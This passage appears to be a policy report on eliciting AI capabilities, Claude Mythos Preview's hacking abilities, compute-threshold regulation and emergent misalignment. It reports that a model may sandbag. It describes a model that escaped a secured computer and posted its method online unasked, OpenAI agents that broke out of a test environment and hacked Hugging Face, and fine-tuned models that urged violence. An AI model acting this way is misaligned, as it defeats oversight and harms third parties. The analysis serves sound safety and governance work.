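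The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the setup. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, though it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The 99.9% result was also less expensive, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best result in the standard setup.

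ARC Prize stands by its standard score because it wants to compare models under identical minimal conditions, and believes that an AI with fully general intelligence should be able to win under them. That is reasonable for a scientific comparison, but a safety tester wants to know what people could do with the model, and the higher score is better evidence of that.

ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already used both settings, so GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 underestimated the abilities of a system available to customers. The result is therefore an imperfect example of users inventing something new after release. The games are also harmless, and a 30-point gap on them doesn't imply a similar gap in a test of pathogen design.

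Outsiders have also found large gains. Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its open-source harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents was promoting its own software, so this is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests. According to Faisal, the method in the winning paper of ARC Prize's 2026 competition gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done, and lets it search that record with code.

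### Do developers already allow for these gains?

A developer could reply that companies already know about these gains. They now train models to reason and use tools before release, so released models already include the easiest improvements. Their safety teams can also test a model with good scaffolding instead of a bare prompt. If so, later users should have much less left to discover.

The best evidence for this reply comes from METR (2024), which tested agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a mixture of moderately easy tasks. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, OpenAI's post-training improved performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to the prompts and tools then produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant. So once a developer has fine-tuned a model competently, outsiders may struggle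 to make it much more dangerous.

This is reassuring about METR's own improvements, but less so about the 26-point gain, which anyone who tested an early version of the model and never repeated the test would have missed. Even a real gain can fail to reach statistical significance. METR also put in only modest effort, and a criminal group or a foreign government might work far longer on one model.

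The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support the developers' reply. OpenAI knew how its own models worked best, so its internal tests could use the right settings from the start. Outside evaluators are the most likely to underestimate a model, because they may use one generic setup for every company. OpenAI writes that it had seen this on another public benchmark. Governments that rely on independent tests therefore need developers to explain how to run their models well.

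Even if testers use the best current method for drawing out a model's capabilities, future methods may draw out more. METR's example testing protocol suggests a safety margin for improvements that a developer might make before the next test, or that outsiders might make, particularly if they steal the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar "safety buffer", in which developers turn on protections before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous.

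The evidence doesn't show how large that margin should be. In the 2023 figures, gains range from zero to a factor of thousands, depending on the task. Anthropic's fixed sixfold buffer, which it dropped in 2024, would have easily covered some of these gains and fallen far short of others. OpenAI's framework treats test results as a lower bound but gives no estimate of how far above that bound a model's capabilities might be.

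Under METR's elicitation guidelines, testers first improve their prompts and tools on a set of practice tasks, then measure the model on separate tasks. METR (2024) wants the final score to represent what people could get from the model with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". How much is plausible depends on who might attack and how soon the model will be tested again.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a stricter version, in which the developer replaces the people it is worried about with a "bounding adversary" who is at least as dangerous. For instance, expert biologists could stand in for novices trying to make a pathogen. If the experts fail with the model's help, real novices should fail too. This conclusion may no longer hold if someone later invents much better scaffolding.

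A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Mowshowitz (2026) lists this among his worries about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Better prompts may not help if a model is trying to fail. Redwood Research suggests building a second model that represents, on pessimistic assumptions, how the first might behave in real use.

### Testing again, releasing weights and naming the setup

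If people can improve a finished model, one test before release isn't enough. Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating the risk assessment when significant new information about a model's capabilities becomes available. A new technique for improving models should count as such information, even if it comes from another company. A scaffold that makes one model much better at hacking may do the same for several others already in use, including some that passed their tests easily.

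Repeated tests are useful only if the developer can act on the results, and it can't recall copies of a model once it has published the weights (the model's parameters). The safety margin for an open release therefore has to cover anything people might later do with the model, while the margin for a hosted model only has to last until the next test.

Outsiders can quickly build on a model once they have its weights, as they did with Meta's LLaMA. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave researchers access to it, and it soon leaked. In March, Stanford researchers trying to recreate ChatGPT fine-tuned LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model for less than $600. They later took their version, Alpaca, offline because of cost and safety concerns, but the code for reproducing it stayed public. Such cheap improvements also weaken rules based on a model's training compute.

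Companies can still release some models openly. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, partly because it lets academics study large models. They compare caution about releasing the most capable models to security researchers' practice of keeping a software flaw secret until its maker has had time to fix it. An old model is also less worrying if criminals can already download a better one, so the right amount of caution depends on what else is available.

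Published results should identify the setup as well as the model. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now labels both kinds of score on its leaderboard. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% without mentioning the adapter.

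A report on a dangerous capability should also state how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, whether the testers fine-tuned it, and whether its safeguards were on. A later team could then tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from a better way of using the old one.

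## A test case from 2026: the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and declined to release it to the public. Commentators have since described its hacking skill as sudden, unexpected and something nobody trained it to do. Each description needs separate evidence, and a fair amount is public for this model.

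### What Anthropic reported

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Their most quoted comparison is with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

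Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 250 attempts by Mythos Preview, so its success rate was 72.4%. Two successes in 250 attempts would be 0.8%. The widely repeated figures of about 1% and 72% are therefore right, but they describe a narrow test. Anthropic gave the models crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and Mozilla had fixed the flaws by then. Anthropic also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach after taking over a web page.

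Mythos Preview made 250 attempts, five from each of 50 types of crash. Whichever crash it started from, almost every success used the same two bugs. The test was therefore closer to one problem repeated 250 times than to 250 different problems, so a model that learns to exploit one or two bugs can go from almost no successes to a high score. Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. It used four bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

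### Was the rise sharp?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. These are the main results from April:

| Test | What it counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
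|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox (Anthropic) | Working attacks | About 1% | 72% |
| About 1,000 open-source projects (Anthropic) | Crashes at the two mildest of five levels | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| The same projects | Full control of the program, the most severe level | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym (Anthropic) | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
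| The same network | Complete attacks in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |

The rows that count only complete attacks start at or near zero. Where partial progress earns credit, or the task is easier, Opus 4.6 was already doing fairly well and the improvement looks more ordinary. (On CyberGym, Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which makes the gain smaller still.) We would expect this pattern from Schaeffer and colleagues' critique. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to combine separate pieces into a complete attack. The rows that count only complete attacks are the relevant ones for that worry.

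None of this shows that the ability was sharp in the strict sense. Showing that would require comparing a series of models that differ in little except scale. Outsiders don't know how much compute Anthropic used for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview is much larger, hacking skill could have risen smoothly with scale and still jumped between the two releases. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi similarly sees no break in the trend after allowing for the model's size and the time that had passed, though he thinks the model crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became "quite scary".

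Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and plots the scores against release dates. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend that earlier models had followed since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The jump to Mythos Preview is large, but on the earlier trend a model as capable would still have appeared around November 2026.

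Anthropic found a similar bend in its own index of general ability, where progress up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. The range is wide because the estimate depends on where the faster period is taken to start. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to place the new model accurately. On the same index, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after the announcement, was back on the earlier trend.

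Epoch AI's figure is mostly about *exploiting* flaws. Sceptics have a stronger case on *finding* them:

- A startup called AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.
- The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, got one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.
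- Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 262% above the 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. The rise might partly measure how hard people were looking.

AISLE's result is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw that someone else has located is easier than finding it in a large codebase. The curl result is stronger evidence, although other AI tools had already searched that code and may have left little to find. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Even some people who had warned about the model became less sure. Wiblin, who had published an explainer video on it days after the announcement, answered "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities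 been overstated?*

Some of the disagreement came from people testing different versions. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI then received a later version, which completed it in six of ten. The later version was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Anyone relying on the first results would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners were using.

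In December, AISI reported a much steeper rise. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new simulated network with stronger security, whose designers had not deliberately left any way to break in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

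A pass-or-fail result can't rise more steeply than that, but a count of successes doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, likewise found a "sharp increase". But evasion rose only from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra, which did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

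### Did anyone see it coming?

People had foreseen this kind of danger for years. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues warned about models skilled at hacking, and that December OpenAI published its first plan for handling such abilities, well before any model came close to having them. By early 2026 the danger was no longer hypothetical. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis for policymakers, notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable jump.

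The size and timing of the next jump were harder to predict. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* comes closest to a baseline from before April. AISI measures time horizons, as METR does, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised that to about 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview instead succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. This comparison exaggerates the surprise somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line. But AISI says both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" its two trends.

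AISI had never offered those trends as predictions, so strictly speaking no forecast failed. Published forecasts that gave a date for a jump this large are hard to find. Even the trend line that Epoch AI drew two months after the event would have placed such a model about seven months later than it actually appeared.

In Anthropic's own account, Carlini and colleagues write that the abilities "emerged very quickly", but also that it "should be no surprise" to see models getting better at writing exploits, and that "the trajectory is clear". That is a reasonable claim about the direction of progress, but it was made after the event and isn't a prediction of a rise from 1% to 72%. Anthropic says that early signs during training suggested very strong general abilities, so it ran a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely. Those signs gave the company some warning, though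 of general strength rather than hacking in particular.

The system card's mention of a "surprise" that "sets a concerning precedent" is about the model's behaviour, though it could be misread as an admission about hacking. Earlier versions of the model had taken reckless steps to finish tasks, and Anthropic hadn't realised how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. The escape demonstrated a capability, but the posting is evidence about the model's dispositions.

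Outsiders also had less information than Anthropic did. In March, the company wrote that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better" at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February. Anyone who relied on the March statement was therefore planning for a model that Anthropic had already surpassed. Part of the surprise in April came from what Anthropic hadn't yet published, and better forecasting methods wouldn't have removed that part.

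AISI's expectation in December was more clearly mistaken. The institute had expected the Zero Energy test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). AISI knew the earlier trends, had already seen Mythos Preview exceed them, and had built the network to be difficult, so a well-informed organisation failed to foresee the result. OpenAI may have been less surprised, since in August it had been unable to rule out that GPT-6 Astra reached its highest hacking threshold.

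### Was the ability untargeted?

Anthropic's claim about training is fairly careful. Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

In this report's terms, they are saying that the ability was untargeted. This is plausible, and it fits Moonshot's later experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro, in which removing security material took away only about a sixth of the model's gain in hacking. But the word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic included security exercises to improve defensive work, or that some coding tasks happened to reward finding flaws. Only Anthropic can check, because the training data is a proprietary mix of web text, other datasets and text written by models.

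The ability had some training signal. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that when they asked the model to exploit some known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs of the same attacks, so it had evidently learned from at least some material on the subject. They also say that its methods were well understood, even where the particular flaws and combinations were new. Because the model could have memorised known flaws, they moved to testing it on undiscovered ones. Its success on those shows that it can apply what it learned to new cases, which is mostly how people who find flaws for a living work.

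A small change of wording can turn the first claim into the second. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, states that Anthropic "didn't train" the model "on security-related tasks". This turns Anthropic's statement about its aims into one about the contents of the training. A reader might conclude that a model can become skilled at hacking without ever practising anything like it.

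### What the response depended on

Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The plan made sense if misuse of the model could do serious damage, if similar models would soon be widely available, and if defenders could use the head start to fix flaws before attackers found them. The second premise had good support even on the day of the announcement, when Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for limited release.

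None of these premises is about emergence. The case for Project Glasswing would be just as strong if Anthropic replaced "emerged" with "improved" throughout its assessment. Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back, so the company based that decision on its test results.

Speed mattered mainly relative to how fast people can repair software. When Anthropic made its announcement, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. If the same ability had arrived over three years, they would have had more time, whether or not anyone had predicted it and wherever it came from. An accurate forecast in 2025 could also have helped by letting them start earlier.

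The British government's advice relied even less on novelty. In April, AISI recommended prompt security updates, strong access controls and good logging, which also protect against human attackers. In November, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible unprecedented rise in attacks, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he blamed old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at enormous scale.

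The NCSC's language changed after the Zero Energy result, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose title claims a sudden change. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the NCSC demanded that organisations reassess their resilience now. They would need to do that even if the models had reached the same level gradually. The urgency depends more on how many real networks are easier to break into than Zero Energy, and on how much difference active defenders would make, which AISI's test was not set up to measure.

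## Do unpredictable jumps undercut training-compute thresholds?

Regulators have to decide which models deserve close attention before anyone has tested them, and most now use training compute to do this. A *compute threshold* is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. The EU AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that an Nvidia A100 chip can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, reaching 10²⁵ would take roughly a thousand of these chips running at full speed for a year.

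| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
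| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Enacted |

In the EU, a model that crosses the compute threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. In California, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties.

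These laws seem to conflict with warnings about emergence. If capabilities jump unpredictably as models grow, nobody can know whether danger starts at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Scrutiny, prediction and clearance

A compute threshold could be used to trigger scrutiny of the models above it, to predict that those models are dangerous, or to declare that the models below it are safe.

Suppose developers release 20 models above the threshold, of which one in ten is dangerous, and 2,000 below it, of which one in a thousand is dangerous. Testing the 20 large models would find two dangerous ones, while testing 20 of the small ones would probably find none. The threshold is therefore useful for choosing which models to test. But it predicts danger poorly, because 18 of the 20 large models are harmless, and it doesn't guarantee that smaller models are safe, because two of the four dangerous models are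 below it.

Unpredictability strengthens the case for scrutiny. If developers could forecast exactly which models would be dangerous, regulators could use those forecasts instead of a compute threshold. They can't, which is partly why Anderljung and colleagues considered using compute. Heim and Koessler likewise think models larger than any existing one are the most important for a threshold to cover, since their dangerous capabilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict.

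But unpredictability alone doesn't justify choosing models by compute. If nobody knew anything about where new dangers would appear, a regulator might as well pick models at random. The argument also needs the premise that new abilities usually appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends this premise by pointing out that the leading language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, even though some smaller models beat some larger ones.

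Using a threshold to predict danger is harder to defend. A sharp rise would help if it always came at the same amount of compute. If every model suddenly became good at hacking at 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator could set the threshold there. But GPT-3 and LaMDA jumped in arithmetic ability at different amounts of compute, so even a harmless, well-studied skill didn't have a single threshold.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. If each correlation were 0.8, and each quantity affected only the next one in the chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.51 (0.8³).

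Unpredictability most weakens the claim that smaller models are safe, because a regulator who can't tell when a skill will appear can't promise that it won't appear below 10²⁵ FLOP. California's legislature didn't make that promise, and it warned in the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

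### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that thresholds as currently implemented are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her first reason is that the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing, because better data, training methods and model designs let developers get more performance from less compute. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

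Parameter counts exaggerate this trend, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. Llama-3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so the six-operations rule gives about 7 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. Llama-3 8B therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it has only about one twenty-second as many parameters. Hooker's point still holds, but the gap is much smaller in FLOP, the unit that the laws use.

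Her second reason is that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws can predict loss, and Hooker grants that code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically. Researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models, and policymakers need forecasts much further ahead than developers do. She also complains that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as a threshold over another number.

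Third, she thinks FLOP are too easy to manipulate or miscount. Here are some of the problems she describes:

- **Work after training.** A model can improve a lot through longer reasoning or access to a search engine, with little or no extra training compute.
- **Combined models.** The laws don't make clear whether to add up the compute of several models that work together, such as a group of agents.
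- **Specialised models.** The 2023 order had a lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences. A developer could keep such data below half of the total and face the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.
- **Safety training.** Two models can have the same compute even though only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Finally, Hooker objects that thresholds draw attention away from the models people already use. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more memorised data, but these problems appear in models trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. In mid-2024, the American threshold covered no released model.

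She would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts each year. Regulators would rank models on an index that combines compute with other measures, including benchmarks for the specific risks they worry about, and examine roughly the top 5 to 10%. This would keep the workload steady and prevent the threshold from becoming obsolete. But because the share is fixed, regulators would examine no more models than before even if every large model became dangerous in the same year. A developer also couldn't tell before training whether its model would be in the top 10%, since that depends on test results and on competitors' models.

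### The reply that thresholds are only a first filter

Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a crude measure and that regulators shouldn't use it alone, but they argue that she misjudges its purpose. They want regulators to use a compute threshold to choose which models get a closer look, and capability tests to decide what the developer must do next. Other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a thorough risk assessment only if an initial check shows that the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

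Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because it is easy to calculate and hard to reduce without making the model worse. It also tracks a company's ability to pay for compliance. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶.

They also say that outsiders, such as companies that rent out computing power, can verify the figures. This is true in principle, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU and the US both relied on developers to report their own compute and had no independent technical way to check it.

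The reply answers much of Hooker's critique. A doctor can use age to decide whom to screen for a disease without believing that everyone over 50 has it. The reply also explains why an imprecise threshold can be acceptable if crossing it has modest consequences. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should go with requirements that are cheaper and easier to reverse. A duty to notify the government easily meets this standard, but a ban on release wouldn't.

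It doesn't fully answer her worry about smaller models, though. Heim and Koessler value the filter partly because it excludes models that are "highly unlikely" to cause large-scale harm, so even a first filter depends on a modest version of the claim that smaller models are safe. *The Closing Window* (2026), about how governments could restrain advanced AI, also treats this claim as a condition for training thresholds to work. Whether the claim remains true depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less compute.

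### What falling compute requirements do to a fixed number

Suppose that training a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that the requirement falls threefold each year. After t years, it is

C(t) = 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

After three years, training an equally dangerous model takes 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That model now crosses neither the European nor the American threshold, though it would have crossed both three years earlier.

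Threefold is close to a well-known estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 work on algorithmic progress Heim and Koessler cite, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That 2.8-fold annual fall would bring 10²⁶ down to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, which would put the compute needed after three years between 7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵. At the slow end, the model would still be above the EU's threshold. The estimate also predates reasoning models and measures text prediction, so the rate for hacking or biology today could be different.

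The price of querying a finished model has also fallen, but that doesn't show that training a model from scratch to have the same ability takes less compute. A company can cut its prices by using cheaper chips, accepting a lower profit or serving a smaller model.

A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but a lower threshold would cover many more developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for the training run in the example would cost $70 million at first and about $2.6 million three years later. They also cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, which would reduce the later cost to about $1 million. At that price, university laboratories and small start-ups could have to file reports meant for the largest companies.

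Regulators might also raise the threshold because they learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or because society gets better at defending itself against them. If the threshold stays fixed, the number of models it covers keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore end up covering ordinary models from many companies while missing smaller models that have become as capable as earlier dangerous ones.

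### Reasoning time, reinforcement learning and distillation

All these laws count compute used in training, but a model can also use compute while it works on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds do not address compute used this way.

Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't help. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If it has 100 billion parameters and writes a million tokens while planning an attack, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one fifty-millionth of the EU's threshold. Those tokens could decide whether the attack succeeds but would barely change the total. Regulators need tests of what the model can do with different amounts of inference compute.

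Compute spent on reinforcement learning is easier to count because it is used during training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute and leave out post-training, including reinforcement learning. At the time, post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and developers repeated it so often that measuring it each time would be a burden.

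That advice now looks wrong. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than K3, largely because of extra post-training, yet the two models would have the same compute total if regulators counted only pretraining. Legislators made a better choice. A recital of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total, and California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even so, a modest amount of well-chosen post-training could make a model much more dangerous without moving it across a threshold.

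*Distillation* means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP while a nearly as capable student stays below it. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the law firm Fenwick doubts that this would be a reliable way to avoid the EU's rules, since the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. The Commission could only do so if someone noticed the student model.

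Training a model across many sites is a different problem, because it doesn't reduce the number of operations. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* and "The Closing Window" both describe it as a threat to thresholds. A government that watches only large data centres might never learn about the training.

### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, accepted much of the criticism. It advised against using compute alone, partly because developers were shifting compute from training to reasoning, and said that compute may work best as an easy initial filter. SB 53's compute threshold fits that role fairly well, since the law mostly requires companies to disclose information. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for future policy. New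 York followed, and so did Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU has kept its training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, though the AI Act allows the Commission to change it as technology develops. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

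In the United States, a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has drawn the opposite complaint. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said on 30 November that it could burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He is right that 10²⁵ no longer marks the frontier. Whether the threshold is too low depends on what a company must do after crossing it. Filling in a form would cost a small developer little, while months of outside testing could cost more than training the model.

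A training-compute threshold for models also doesn't settle which events a company must report. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

In November, California published recommendations that rely less on size. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The cap depends on what a company does with its models, so a laboratory couldn't avoid it by training more efficiently.

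### Capability and developer triggers

A capability trigger would apply stricter rules once a model passes a test, for example by breaking into a well-defended network. The test measures something much closer to what people fear, and the trigger would cover a small, distilled or heavily post-trained model as readily as a huge one. But the test is possible only after some training, and it has the weaknesses of any capability test, including missed abilities and deliberately low scores.

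One compromise is *effective compute*, which adjusts the FLOP count for improvements in training methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers don't agree on which result to use for the comparison, and an outsider would need a company's secrets to check the adjusted count. Test results can still help regulators choose an ordinary compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects them as the main trigger for a pause in development, but proposes using them to adjust the compute threshold over time.

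A developer trigger would apply to a company based on its revenue or spending. A company knows its revenue before it trains anything, and can't escape the trigger by splitting its compute among several models. The trigger could also cover small distilled models and models the company uses only internally. But it could cover a rich company that makes nothing dangerous and miss a start-up with almost no revenue whose model helps people build weapons. The California report considers generic developer-level thresholds undesirable for now.

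SB 53 combines a revenue test with a compute threshold. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, revenue determines which companies have the heavier duties, but any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. A start-up with little revenue therefore still has to report if its model is very large, but not if its model is small and dangerous. To find that small model, a regulator would need a capability test and a reason to run it.

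## "Emergent misalignment" and other emergent dispositions

Since 2025, researchers have also used "emergent" for changes in how a model behaves, which can differ greatly between models with the same capabilities. *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow bad task. It has little in common with the emergent abilities of Wei and colleagues, who compared what models of different sizes could do. Researchers studying emergent misalignment usually train one finished model a little more and examine what it now tends to do.

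### Insecure code and harmful advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code containing a security flaw, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). When they then asked the model about other things, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

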